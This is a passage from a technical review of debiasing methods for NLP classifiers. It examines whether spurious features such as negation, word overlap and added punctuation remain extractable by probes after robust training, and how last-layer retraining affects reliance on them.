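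Mendelson and Belinkov describe such differences as subtle and mostly within the variation between runs. But the debiased average was higher than the standard model's on all nine properties, so there may be a small general effect. The increases range from about 1 to 7 percent, excluding sentence length, where the standard model's score varied widely between runs. For overlap in MultiNLI, the increases were 12 to 53 percent, far too large for such an effect to explain. For negation they were 7 to 18 percent, so a general effect could account for a larger share of them.

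### Whether more robust models encode more

Mendelson and Belinkov's main claim is that the more a method debiases a model's predictions, the more extractable the spurious feature becomes. This is stronger than claiming that debiased models still encode the feature. They support it with correlations between compression and the gain in accuracy on a test set where the spurious correlation does not hold. The last column below gives the correlation needed for significance at the two-sided 5 percent level.

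| Feature | Dataset | Debiased models | Correlation | Needed for significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | SNLI | 6 | 0.757 | 0.811 |
| Negation | MultiNLI | 7 | −0.257 | 0.754 |
| Negation | FEVER | 7 | 0.289 | 0.754 |
| Overlap | SNLI | 7 | 0.752 | 0.754 |
| Overlap | MultiNLI | 8 | 0.358 | 0.707 |
| Subsequence | SNLI | 7 | 0.672 | 0.754 |
| Subsequence | MultiNLI | 8 | 0.626 | 0.707 |

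Six of the seven correlations are positive, but none is statistically significant. With so few models, the estimates are very imprecise. For example, the 95 percent confidence interval for the correlation of 0.626 runs from about −0.14 to 0.92. The seven correlations are also not independent, because the overlap and subsequence results for a dataset come from the same models.

The SNLI overlap correlation, which comes closest to significance, depends heavily on the two models with lower compression than standard training. Those two also gained the least on HANS. Without them, the correlation falls to about 0.2 across five models, calculated from the rounded averages.

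The robustness scores are noisy. On the non-entailed overlap pairs in HANS, the score of Mendelson and Belinkov's standard model had a standard deviation of 18.8 points. In Ravuru and Srivastava's 2026 experiments, BERT scored 9.5 percent on the same kind of pairs after standard training and 54.3 percent after product of experts, with standard deviations of 9.8 and 18.9 points over three seeds. Such noise would tend to weaken a real correlation, so these results do not rule one out.

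### Later studies of the same methods

Three later studies repeated the comparison with similar probes. For word overlap in MultiNLI, they found the following compression scores:

| Study | Encoder | Standard | Product of experts | Focal loss | Confidence regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mendelson and Belinkov, 2021 | BERT-base | 3.2 | 3.6–4.2 | 4.0–4.9 | 4.6 |
| Joshi and colleagues, 2022 | RoBERTa-large | 3.5 | 4.2 | 3.9 | – |
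| Lyu and colleagues, 2022 | BERT-base | 3.3 | 3.7 | 3.7 (γ = 1) | 4.3 |
| Korakakis and colleagues, 2025 | BERT-base | 2.9 | 3.9 | – | 4.5 |

Joshi and colleagues extended the result to a larger and better pretrained encoder. For negation, compression scores rose only from 2.6 to 2.8 with product of experts and 2.9 with focal loss. They give no standard deviations, so these differences may be noise. In one case, overlap with focal loss, compression rose but probe accuracy fell from 90.5 to 88.3 percent.

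The most direct replication is *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding* by Lyu, Li and colleagues (2022). They used the same TinyBERT bias-only model for every method and trained every main model for five epochs, whereas both had differed between methods in the 2021 experiments. They probed for all three features in MultiNLI and SNLI and for negation in FEVER. Average compression was higher with reweighting, product of experts and confidence regularisation than with standard training in all 21 comparisons. Some of the differences were tiny. For negation in MultiNLI, for example, compression was 2.47 with product of experts and 2.44 with standard training.

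These 21 comparisons support the claim that down-weighting tends to make spurious features more extractable, but Lyu and colleagues' results do not support a simple link between extractability and robustness. Confidence regularisation had the highest compression of the three methods in all seven cases, yet it gained the least on both HANS and FEVER-Symmetric. On HANS, it reached 64.9 percent, compared with 66.2 for reweighting and 67.3 for product of experts.

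Lyu and colleagues' own method is a clearer counterexample. It adds a contrastive loss that pulls together the representations of examples with the same label but dissimilar spurious features, and pushes apart those of examples with different labels that the bias-only model treats as similar. HANS accuracy rose from 61.2 percent with standard training to 68.3 percent, the best result in their comparison, while compression for overlap fell from 3.3 to 2.8. The method reduces the encoding of spurious features but doesn't eliminate it, since a probe could still detect negation with 80.3 percent accuracy.

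Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, compared ten debiasing methods on BERT-base. Their own method mixes the representation of each example that fits the spurious correlation with that of an exception with the same label. It had the highest HANS accuracy, 75.6 percent, and the lowest compression for overlap, 2.7. The method made the model much more robust without making overlap easier to extract, but its compression is too close to the 2.9 of standard training to show that it removes the feature.

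Across these ten methods, the correlation between HANS accuracy and compression for overlap is about −0.5, again calculated from the published averages. It isn't statistically significant, and several of the methods don't use down-weighting, but its sign is the opposite of what Mendelson and Belinkov found for the same feature and dataset. The probing results for product of experts and Just Train Twice are identical in every cell, including the standard deviations, so one of the two rows is probably a copying error.

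The relationship may also depend on the kind of feature. Research on gender bias has used compression itself as a measure of bias. According to *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025), Orgad and colleagues (2022) found that the extractability of gender correlated more strongly with biased behaviour than other measures of a model's internal bias. A method that makes gender more extractable might therefore deserve more suspicion than one that makes word overlap more extractable.

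If debiasing targets the wrong feature, another spurious feature can become easier to extract while the model also relies on it more. Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023), in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, tested this with six artificial tasks, each with one spurious feature that the debiasing method targeted and another that it did not. They measured how often BERT's predictions followed each feature, where 0.5 means no dependence. For the targeted feature, the score was 0.85 to 0.99 with standard training and about 0.5 with product of experts.

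Product of experts had the opposite effect on the untargeted feature, raising dependence from 0.75 to 1.00 on a task about synonyms and antonyms and from 0.73 to 1.00 on a commonsense task. Confidence regularisation changed dependence less, and on the commonsense task it lowered dependence on the untargeted feature to 0.65. These experiments didn't use probes, but they show why a rise in compression should be paired with a behavioural test of the same feature. In Mendelson and Belinkov's MultiNLI experiments, accuracy on the hard set for negation barely changed, so their results don't show whether the models relied less on negation.

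All four probing studies used encoders. Korakakis and colleagues also used their method to train GPT-2 and T5 models of up to 3 billion parameters, and found similar gains in robustness. GPT-2 large, for example, improved from 70.8 to 77.4 percent on HANS. But they measured only accuracy for these models, so it remains unclear whether down-weighting makes spurious features more extractable in decoder models such as GPT-2.

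## Why some features stay encoded and others fade

Word overlap and negation usually remain easy to extract after debiasing. Joshi and colleagues argue that this is because a model needs them to predict the label correctly. On their account, a feature that has no effect on the label should become harder to extract once it stops correlating with the label.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Some words, like "pizza" in Eisenstein's examples, correlate with a label without affecting it, while others, like "not", help determine it. A film title such as "Titanic" is also of the first kind. Positive reviews may often mention it because famous films tend to get good reviews, but replacing it with another title would not change a review's sentiment.

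Joshi and colleagues distinguish the two cases with a pair of probabilities from research on causation. Let xᵢ be the feature, x₋ᵢ the rest of the input and y the label. Y(Xᵢ = xᵢ) is the label an example would have if the feature were set to xᵢ, and Y(Xᵢ ≠ xᵢ) is the label it would have if the feature were replaced with something else.

The probability of necessity (PN) applies to examples that have both the feature and the label. It is the chance that replacing the feature would change the label:

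PN(xᵢ, y | x₋ᵢ) = P(Y(Xᵢ ≠ xᵢ) ≠ y | Xᵢ = xᵢ, X₋ᵢ = x₋ᵢ, Y = y)

For example, "I don't love dogs" contradicts the premise "I love dogs". Suppose the words that could replace "don't" are "really", "still", "also" and "never", all equally likely. Only "never" keeps the contradiction, so the probability of necessity is 0.75.

The probability of sufficiency (PS) applies to examples that have neither the feature nor the label. It is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label:

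PS(xᵢ, y | x₋ᵢ) = P(Y(Xᵢ = xᵢ) = y | Xᵢ ≠ xᵢ, X₋ᵢ = x₋ᵢ, Y ≠ y)

With the same premise, the hypothesis "I love cats" is neutral, and adding "don't" keeps it neutral, so the probability of sufficiency for contradiction is 0. If the hypothesis is "I love dogs", adding "don't" produces a contradiction, so the probability is 1.

Necessity varies with context too. "The woman angrily remarked 'This will not work!'" contradicts "The woman was happy" even if the "not" is removed, so the word isn't necessary there. Joshi and colleagues therefore average the probabilities of necessity and sufficiency over contexts. They define a feature's spuriousness as 1 − PS, which makes almost every word spurious to some degree, and they acknowledge that this may be too strict for language. They call a feature with low sufficiency necessary if its probability of necessity is high, and irrelevant if that probability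 is low.

The two kinds of feature call for different tests of reliance. If a feature is irrelevant, a researcher can change it and check that the prediction stays the same. If it is necessary, the correct prediction may change as well, so the researcher has to find out whether the model treats the feature as enough on its own. Patil, Maharana and Bansal (2023), in *Debiasing Multimodal Models via Causal Information Minimization*, did both for models that answer questions about images. When they used images edited to remove objects irrelevant to the question, the accuracy of their standard model fell from 41.2 to 35.0 percent. For necessary features, such as the opening words "Is this person", they measured sufficiency as

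λ = Σ KL(f(x_s) ‖ U) / Σ KL(f(x) ‖ U)

Here f(x) is the model's distribution over answers for the full input, f(x_s) is its distribution when all of the question except the opening words is masked, and U is the uniform distribution. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far each distribution is from U, so λ is the share of the model's certainty that remains after masking. Their debiasing methods lowered λ for both question types they tested.

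### Estimating necessity

To estimate necessity, Joshi and colleagues masked the feature in a sentence, had RoBERTa-large fill the gap with something else, and judged themselves whether the label had changed. Their estimates were 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for word overlap, and 0 for "!!", which they had added to the ends of hypotheses.

These estimates come from 20 randomly chosen examples, but it is unclear whether that means 20 per feature or 20 in all. With 20 per feature, the 95 percent confidence intervals would be roughly 0.58 to 0.92 for negation, 0.48 to 0.85 for overlap and 0 to 0.16 for punctuation. That would be enough to distinguish punctuation from the other two, but not to rank negation above overlap.

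The estimates also depend on what replaces the feature. Joshi and colleagues illustrate overlap with the premise "The doctor was paid by the actor":

| Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|
| The actor paid the doctor. | entailment |
| The teacher paid the doctor. | neutral |
| The actor liked the doctor. | neutral |
| The actor paid the guard. | neutral |
| An actor paid the doctor. | entailment |

A paraphrase can reduce overlap and keep the entailment, although overlap appears necessary when words are replaced at random, because a random word usually changes the meaning. Ravuru and Srivastava describe overlap and negation as logically independent of the label. They used a language model to rewrite sentences to remove these features, and 94 of the 100 accepted rewrites they checked kept their label. This doesn't contradict an estimate of 0.7 or 0.8, because their procedure rejects rewrites that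 appear to change the label. Their result shows that label-preserving replacements often exist, but it doesn't show that they are common among all possible replacements.

Necessity scores for a model's own decisions depend just as much on what replaces the original text. In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) measured how often changing one part of a prompt changed a language model's rating of the prompt's risk. For the factor the model had named as most important, the score was 0.71 when they substituted contrasting content and 0.31 when they reworded the same kind of risk.

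The choice of replacement may matter less to the argument about encoding when the feature is negation. Replacing "not happy" with "unhappy" removes the word "not", but the model still has to represent the negation in some form. A paraphrase that removes overlap may leave nothing equivalent to represent. Joshi and colleagues therefore have a weaker case for calling overlap necessary than for calling negation necessary, even though their estimates for the two are close.

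### Why a needed feature might stay encoded

According to Joshi and colleagues, a necessary feature stays encoded because it affects the label only in combination with other features. For example, the label may depend on whether a sentence contains "not good" or "not bad". A model that learns such combinations has to encode information about "not", which a probe can use to detect the word. Balancing the labels doesn't remove this information, because it doesn't change how "not" combines with "good".

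The argument shows that the model must represent "not" at some point, but it doesn't show that this information must survive to the last layer. Once the model has worked out the label, it could discard everything else. Whether it does depends on how it computes the combination.

The simplest case is exclusive or (XOR), where the label is 1 if exactly one of two conditions holds. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, point out that a network can compute XOR in several ways, which leave different patterns in its representation. Suppose the conditions are that two symbols match and that a marker is present. A network might use one unit that detects "at least one" and another that detects "both", or it might use one unit for "match only" and another for "marker only":

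| Match | Marker | Label | At least one, both | Match only, marker only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| no | yes | 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| yes | no | 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| yes | yes | 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

A linear classification layer can compute the label from either pair of units, by subtracting "both" from "at least one" or by adding "match only" to "marker only". But each pair gives the same vector to two of the four cases, one with the marker and one without. If the four cases are equally common, the best possible probe for the marker is therefore right 75 percent of the time. Its accuracy would be 50 percent if the representation contained only the label, and 100 percent if it contained all four units, because the probe could then add "both" and "marker only".

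Even when a model always predicts the correct label, a necessary feature can therefore be fully, partly or not at all extractable from its last representation. By Joshi and colleagues' argument, the feature is likely to persist, especially in a wide network that may compute the combination in several ways at once, but only experiments can show how much of the feature remains.

### The synthetic test

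Joshi and colleagues first tested their explanation on artificial data, where they could give the same marker two different roles. Each input was a sequence of ten whole numbers from a vocabulary of 1,000, and the marker was the number 2.

- In the task where the marker is irrelevant, the label is 1 if the first two numbers are identical.
- In the task where it is necessary, the label is 1 if either the first two numbers are identical or a 2 is present, but not both.

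For each task, they generated datasets in which the correlation between the marker and the label ranged from strong to none. On each dataset, they trained an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sequence one item at a time. Then they trained linear probes to detect the marker from each network's last layer.

When the marker was necessary, its compression stayed high at every level of correlation with the label, even when the two were independent. When it was irrelevant, its compression fell as the correlation weakened.

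The case with no correlation is the most informative, because the marker alone doesn't predict the label, yet a model can't do the XOR task without it. If the marker appears in half of the sequences, a model that uses only the marker gets 50 percent of the labels right in either task. In the XOR task, a model that ignores the marker also gets only 50 percent, because a match means label 1 without the marker and label 0 with it.

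The marker is the same number in both tasks, so differences in how easy it is to detect can't explain the result. This makes the synthetic test the cleanest evidence that a feature's necessity for the task affects whether it stays encoded. However, the networks had no pretraining. A pretrained encoder starts with a lot of information about its input, which it may keep even if the task doesn't need it.

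### Results for RoBERTa-large

Joshi and colleagues then fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on MultiNLI, using overlap and negation as the necessary features and the added "!!" as the irrelevant one. They edited the data so that a quarter of the hypotheses ended in "!!", and 90 percent of those were neutral. They compared standard training with four debiasing methods:

| Training method | Negation: compression | Negation: probe accuracy | Overlap: compression | Overlap: probe accuracy | Punctuation: compression | Punctuation: probe accuracy |
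|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.6 | 86.7% | 3.5 | 90.5% | 47.6 | 100% |
| Subsampling | 2.6 | 87.8% | 3.6 | 91.5% | 10.2 | 97.7% |
| Product of experts | 2.8 | 88.9% | 4.2 | 91.3% | 42.9 | 99.9% |
| Debiased focal loss | 2.9 | 89.2% | 3.9 | 88.3% | 48.5 | 100% |
| Group DRO | 2.8 | 89.8% | 4.7 | 91.5% | 14.7 | 100% |

The results for subsampling and Group DRO fit the explanation well. With subsampling, compression for punctuation fell from 47.6 to 10.2, so sending the probe's labels took almost five times as many bits, while compression for overlap and negation hardly changed. Group DRO made punctuation much harder to extract but gave overlap the highest compression of any method. A general loss of information can't explain these opposite effects.

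Subsampled models also train on fewer examples, which could itself affect extractability. But Group DRO keeps all the examples, and it too reduced compression for punctuation by more than two thirds, so the smaller training set is unlikely to be the main reason for the drop.

Joshi and colleagues report neither error bars nor the number of random seeds. The difference between 3.5 and 3.6 for overlap is probably meaningless, as are most of the differences for negation, but the drops from 47.6 to 10.2 and 14.7 are probably too large to be noise.

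### What necessity does not explain

Necessity alone does not decide which features persist. If it did, punctuation should have faded under every method that weakens its link to the label, but product of experts barely reduced its compression, from 47.6 to 42.9, and focal loss raised it slightly, to 48.5. Joshi and colleagues summarize their results as showing that the irrelevant feature becomes harder to extract after debiasing, but this is true of only three of their four methods, and clearly true of only two.

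The small drop in compression for punctuation with product of experts is even smaller than it looks. A compression of C for a yes-or-no feature means that each label takes an average of 1/C bits to encode. Going from 47.6 to 42.9 adds about 0.002 bits per label, while the rise for overlap under the same method, from 3.5 to 4.2, removes about 0.048 bits. The change for punctuation is about 20 times smaller, though this comparison is rough because the two probing sets differ.

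The loss functions may explain some of this. As the earlier derivation showed, the best main model under focal loss at γ = 2 gives a label less probability when a spurious feature points to it. The model has to detect "!!" to do this, so the loss makes an irrelevant feature useful.

Product of experts makes a spurious feature useful to the model only if the bias-only model is inaccurate, and balanced data don't make it useful. So whether a feature stays encoded probably depends on whether it helps the model reduce its training loss, as well as on whether the true label depends on it.

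Necessity also does not explain why some features are much easier to extract than others. Compression is lowest for negation, which has the highest estimated necessity, and by far the highest for punctuation, which has the lowest. Although punctuation, the irrelevant feature, faded relative to its own starting point, a probe could still detect "!!" with 97.7 percent accuracy after subsampling, higher than for overlap or negation under any method.

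A simple feature can be easy to extract whether or not the model needs it. In *Representation biases* (2025), Lampinen, Chan and colleagues describe a network that learned to output an easy feature and a hard feature of its input, both with perfect accuracy. The easy feature accounted for over half of the variance in the last hidden layer and the hard one for about 5 percent, although the network used them in the same way. Detecting two exclamation marks at the end of a sentence is probably much easier than comparing the words of two sentences, so the gap between punctuation and overlap is not surprising. The order in which a network learns features also contributes to such differences.

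Features that a model never needed can also persist from before training. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained image classifiers on pictures in which shape, colour and texture varied independently. Even in untrained networks, a linear probe could detect all three features well above chance, and colour perfectly from some layers. Training a network to classify one feature made the other two harder to detect, but the probe could still detect them above chance. Irrelevant features therefore faded, as Joshi and colleagues would expect, but only partly. They faded even less in Ravichander and colleagues' sentence encoders, which encoded verb tense about equally well whether or not it varied in their training data.

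Joshi and colleagues do not report how extractable "!!" was from the pretrained encoder, so a compression of 10.2 could have two explanations. Training on balanced data may have suppressed information the encoder already had. Or the encoder may have started near 10.2, in which case balanced training barely changed how extractable the feature was, and biased training made it more extractable in the other models. The second explanation is plausible because Mendelson and Belinkov found that standard fine-tuning accounted for most of the rise in compression for overlap and negation.

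### Training on one group and testing on the other

Joshi and colleagues predict that balancing equalises accuracy only for irrelevant features. This is because the evidence that determines the label doesn't depend on whether an irrelevant feature is present, but it may depend on whether a necessary one is.

To test the prediction, they fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on only one group of MultiNLI examples at a time, with all three labels equally common. For overlap, the premise contained more than 80 percent of the hypothesis's words in the high group and less than 20 percent in the low group. For punctuation, they divided the examples by whether the hypothesis ended in "!!".

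Models trained on examples with "!!" did about as well on examples without it. Models trained on high-overlap examples did poorly on low-overlap ones, especially on entailment, even though overlap and label were uncorrelated throughout training.

The failure on low-overlap examples therefore can't come from a learned rule that overlap means entailment. Joshi and colleagues suggest that the two groups require different knowledge. With high overlap, a model can often recognise entailment from the meanings of single words. "It stayed cold for the whole week" entails "It stayed cold for the entire week" because "whole" and "entire" mean the same. With low overlap, it may need to know about the world. For example, inferring "He stays in a cold place" from "He lives in the northern part of Canada" requires knowing that northern Canada is cold. *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in NLP* (He, 2022),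 a talk on the same research, describes this as a problem of new or rare features. Breaking the correlation lets a model learn the evidence in its training examples, but doesn't add evidence that those examples lack.

However, the comparison between overlap and punctuation is not entirely fair, because Joshi and colleagues added or deleted "!!" themselves but did not edit the overlap examples. Sentences with and without "!!" should therefore be otherwise similar, while pairs with high and low overlap may also differ in length, topic and style. A naturally occurring irrelevant feature could bring similar differences. For instance, reviews of famous films may use different language from reviews of obscure ones, even though a film's fame doesn't determine whether a review is positive.

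The RoBERTa-large table has the same problem because its only irrelevant feature is an artificial string, while both necessary features occur naturally. A fairer test would insert the same marker into real sentences and make it change the label in one version of the task but not the other, as the synthetic experiment did with the number 2.

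## How the classification layer can ignore a feature that stays encoded

A probe and a classification layer are both linear functions of the same representation, but they can use different parts of it. The layer can therefore give a spurious feature no weight while a probe still detects it, so a developer can often make a model more robust by refitting the layer alone. But if the representation still contains the feature, refitting the layer on biased data can bring the bias back.

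### The directions a linear layer uses

A classification layer with three labels computes a score for each label k from the representation z:

s_k = w_k · z + b_k

The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities. The ratio of any two probabilities is exp(s_j − s_k), so the probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. Three scores have two independent differences, such as s₁ − s₃ and s₂ − s₃, which depend on z through the vectors w₁ − w₃ and w₂ − w₃. If a vector is perpendicular to both, adding it to z changes none of the probabilities. In a 768-dimensional representation, such vectors form a 766-dimensional subspace. With 28 labels, the subspace still has 741 dimensions.

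Suppose that the word "never" shifts the average representation by a vector d. A probe can detect the word if this shift is large compared with how much sentences ordinarily vary along d. The shift changes the predictions only to the extent that d lies along the two directions the classification layer uses. If d pointed in a random direction, on average about 0.3 percent (2/768) of its squared length would lie along those two. Under standard training d won't be random, because when "never" predicts the label, a layer that responds to it has a lower loss.

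A two-number representation like the one in the earlier example shows how much the classification layer's weights can matter. Let z₁ be 1 if the premise and hypothesis conflict and −1 if they don't, and let z₂ be 1 if the hypothesis contains "never" and 0 if it doesn't. The model answers "contradiction" when its score is positive.

| Conflict | "never" | z₁, z₂ | Score z₁ + 2z₂ | Score z₁ + 0z₂ |
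|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 1, 1 | 3 | 1 |
| yes | no | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| no | yes | −1, 1 | 1 (wrong) | −1 |
| no | no | −1, 0 | −1 | −1 |

Setting one weight to zero raises worst-group accuracy from 0 to 100 percent and leaves the representation unchanged.

This works only because the representation has a separate number for conflict. If it contained only the sum z₁ + 2z₂, the second and third rows would both have the value 1, and no classification layer could tell them apart.

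### Refitting only the last layer

The two-number example assumes that a model relying on a spurious feature has also learned the useful ones. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that this is often true of image classifiers. They used Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photos pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The task is to tell landbirds from waterbirds, and the background matches the type of bird in 95 percent of the training images.

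A network trained on these images had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8 percent. When the researchers replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey, its accuracy was 93.7 percent, close to the 95.5 percent of a network trained only on grey backgrounds. In a version of the data where every training image had a matching background, worst-group accuracy fell to 38.4 percent, but accuracy on grey backgrounds was still 94 percent. These networks had already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so they may have learned a lot about birds from it.

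Kirichenko and colleagues found similar results in networks without pretraining. They made each image from two pictures, one above the other. The top was a handwritten 0 or 1, which served as the spurious feature, and the bottom was a harder picture that determined the label. When the digit always matched the label in training, the networks had a worst-group accuracy of 0 percent. To test what the networks had learned, the researchers fitted a new linear classifier to the frozen representation, using data in which the two halves were independent. Blanking out the top half wasn't a fair test, because an empty space looks more like a 1 than a 0. The new classifier recovered the label well when the lower half showed digits or clothing. When the lower half showed cars and trucks, the hardest case, it did well only if the digit didn't match the label in at least 1 percent of the training images.

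This procedure is also a debiasing method, called last-layer retraining or deep feature reweighting:

1. Train the whole model in the standard way on the biased data.
2. Discard the classification layer and freeze the rest of the model.
3. Compute representations for held-out examples, with an equal number from each group.
4. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the label from these representations, with a penalty on large weights. Repeat this for ten random balanced subsets and average the results.

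The smallest of MultiNLI's six held-out groups has 613 examples, so a balanced subset has at most 3,678. The new layer for BERT-base has 2,307 parameters, and the model's other 110 million or so stay fixed. Negation is therefore exactly as extractable after refitting as before, and any change in the model's reliance on it comes from the new layer.

Izmailov and colleagues refitted the last layer of BERT after several kinds of training. Worst-group accuracies were:

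| Training method | MultiNLI: original layer | MultiNLI: refitted layer | CivilComments: original layer | CivilComments: refitted layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 67.5% | 72.6% | 61.0% | 78.8% |
| Group reweighting | 62.0% | 71.6% | 73.5% | 79.3% |
| Group DRO | 70.1% | 71.8% | 70.6% | 80.2% |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 73.5% | 73.3% | 80.4% | 77.3% |

The four MultiNLI models differed by up to 11.5 points with their original classification layers, but by at most 1.7 after those layers were refitted. On CivilComments, refitting reduced the range from 19.4 points to 2.9. Refitting did not help the models trained with early-stopped Group DRO, so their original layers probably weighted the features about as well as a new layer could. The models trained for longer without early stopping had worse layers, but their representations still contained the useful information.

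Izmailov and colleagues conclude that robust training mainly improves the last layer. The evidence on MultiNLI is weaker than their table suggests, because Sagawa and colleagues and Idrissi and colleagues both got about 78 percent with Group DRO. Refitting the last layer of a standard model closes 85 percent of the gap to the 73.5 percent in Izmailov's table, but only about half of the gap to 78 percent. The rest could come from a better representation. Refitting also uses held-out examples with group labels, which standard training does not.

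The choice of encoder mattered more than the training method. DeBERTa-large, a larger and more recent encoder, reached 81.2 percent on the worst MultiNLI group with standard training alone and 84.8 percent with a refitted layer.

### How fine-tuning changes the encoding of negation

Izmailov and colleagues also fitted linear classifiers to detect negation words in MultiNLI hypotheses. They report accuracy on the group where each classifier does worst, a stricter measure than the average accuracy most probing studies use. The next table compares encoders before and after standard fine-tuning. The label figures are worst-group accuracies with a refitted layer.

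| Encoder | Negation: before | Negation: after | Negation: change in points | Label: before | Label: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 69.9% | 83.6% | +13.7 | 37.4% | 73.8% |
| BERT-large | 57.6% | 81% | +23.4 | 34.4% | 76.6% |
| DeBERTa-base | 77% | 80% | +3 | 58.5% | 82.3% |
| DeBERTa-large | 66.4% | 68.3% | +1.9 | 61.8% | 84.8% |

Fine-tuning made negation much easier to decode in both BERT models, which agrees with Mendelson and Belinkov's probes, but made little difference in the DeBERTa models. The paper describes both the useful and the spurious information as significantly more decodable after training in all four encoders, but the 1.9-point rise in DeBERTa-large is weak evidence of this. Another table in the paper gives 79.0 percent for BERT-large instead of 81, so differences of two or three points may mean little.

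DeBERTa-large is the best of the four models at the task, yet negation is hardest to decode from its last-layer representation. The model may already have combined "not" with the surrounding words by that layer, although evidence from one model isn't enough to establish this.

The weaker models encoded negation strongly but had poor robustness. When Izmailov and colleagues trained a randomly initialized BERT-base on MultiNLI alone, negation was decodable with 94.9 percent accuracy, but the model's worst-group accuracy was 26.0 percent. Increasing weight decay from 0 to 3 in a pretrained BERT-base raised the decodability of negation from 83.6 to 94.4 percent and lowered worst-group accuracy from 66.1 to 43.0 percent. Negation may have been easy to decode because these models learned little about inference and had little else to encode.

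All these measurements come from models with standard training. Izmailov and colleagues' tables don't show how well negation can be decoded after Group DRO or reweighting, so their conclusion about robust training covers only the useful features. Joshi and colleagues partly fill this gap with probes of RoBERTa-large, which detected negation slightly better after Group DRO than after standard training.

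The results for images were mixed. Gender became harder to decode during training in many of the networks that classified hair colour in photographs of celebrities. The decodability of backgrounds in Waterbirds showed no consistent trend.

### Why a network keeps both features

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, studied how useful and spurious features come to coexist in a network. Their inputs were strings of +1s and −1s. In one task, the label was the product of ten of these numbers and the spurious feature was the product of four others. The spurious feature was easier to learn, because products of more numbers are much harder for a network to learn. They varied λ, the share of training examples in which the spurious feature equals the label. At λ = 0.5, the spurious feature and the label are independent.

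With λ = 0.9, a network with 100 hidden neurons learned the spurious feature first and the useful one later. The neurons that had learned the spurious feature kept most of their weight on the four spurious numbers, while other neurons gradually learned the ten useful numbers. Qiu and colleagues' partial explanation is that, under simplifying assumptions, once a neuron depends mostly on the spurious numbers, its average gradient on the useful ones is zero, so training does not tend to shift its weight to them.

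To explain why the spurious neurons keep their influence, they treat the network's score as the sum of two parts. The useful part pushes the score towards the correct label by an amount γ_c, and the spurious part pushes it by γ_s towards whichever label the spurious feature indicates. The two parts add up when the features agree and partly cancel when they disagree, so the average loss is

L = −λ log φ(γ_c + γ_s) − (1 − λ) log φ(γ_c − γ_s)

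where φ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). For a fixed γ_c, the loss is lowest when

λ (1 − φ(γ_c + γ_s)) = (1 − λ) (1 − φ(γ_c − γ_s))

Solving this equation gives the best value of γ_s at each stage of learning:

| γ_c | Best γ_s at λ = 0.9 | Best γ_s at λ = 0.6 | Best γ_s at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (useful feature not learned) | 2.20 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.28 | 0.23 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.11 | 0.20 | 0 |
| very large | 1.10 | 0.20 | 0 |

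Before the network learns the useful feature, the best γ_s is log(λ/(1 − λ)). As γ_c grows, the best γ_s falls toward half that value. Qiu and colleagues state that it falls to zero in this limit, but that doesn't follow from the equation. The correction strengthens their main point, because training on correlated data still favors putting some weight on the spurious feature, however well the network has learned the useful one.

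This weight may have no effect on accuracy. With λ = 0.9 and γ_c = 5, the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.998 when the features agree and 0.98 when they disagree. It classifies every example correctly, although the spurious feature still affects its confidence.

In these experiments, whether a network kept the spurious feature depended on λ. When λ was high, a newly fitted linear layer could still recover the feature after long training, and the spurious neurons kept large weights, even with regularisation. When λ was about 0.6, the network learned the spurious feature early but partly forgot it as it learned the useful feature. The best values of γ_s at λ = 0.6 were small, which fits this pattern, though these values describe the output rather than the hidden neurons.

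The model also accounts for the success of last-layer retraining, because balanced data have λ = 0.5, where the best γ_s is zero. Qiu and colleagues compared the average size of the last layer's weights on the two sets of neurons:

| Last layer | Useful neurons | Spurious neurons | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.53 | 0.97 | 1.6 |
| Refitted on the biased data | 0.57 | 0.16 | 3.6 |
| Refitted on balanced data | 0.57 | 0.01 | 57 |

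The hidden neurons are the same in all three rows, but refitting on balanced data almost removed the spurious neurons' influence on the output. Refitting on biased data helped a little too, probably because regularisation shrank the less useful weights more.

Networks trained on photographs showed a similar separation. On the Waterbirds dataset, a layer fitted to detect the bird gave substantial weight to 135 neurons, and one fitted to detect the background gave substantial weight to 72. Only 6 neurons were in both groups.

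Useful and spurious features may be harder to separate in natural language. Qiu and colleagues assume that they are separate parts of the input, but note that MultiNLI violates this assumption because removing a negation word can change what a sentence means. A layer that ignored every neuron sensitive to "not" could lose information needed for the task. This might be one reason refitting gains only 5 points on MultiNLI in Izmailov and colleagues' experiments, compared with 22 on Waterbirds and 45 on the celebrity photographs.

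### When the useful features are missing

A refitted layer can only use what the representation contains. *Freeze then Train* (Ye, Zou and Zhang, 2023) shows that standard training can produce a representation in which the useful feature is too weak to recover. This happens when the useful feature predicts the training labels less reliably than the spurious one does.

They analyse a linear network that predicts a number y from a useful feature x₁ and a spurious feature x₂. In training, y equals x₁ plus noise of variance η_c², and x₂ equals y plus noise of variance η_s². The best predictor then gives x₁ a share α of the weight and x₂ the rest, where

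α = η_s² / (η_c² + η_s²)

In the test data, x₂ contains only noise. If the network compresses its input to a single number, that number is a fixed mixture of x₁ and x₂, and a refitted layer can only rescale it.

| Noise in useful feature (η_c) | Noise in spurious feature (η_s) | Weight on useful feature (α) | Share of the mixture's test variance due to useful feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 96% |
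| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 28% |

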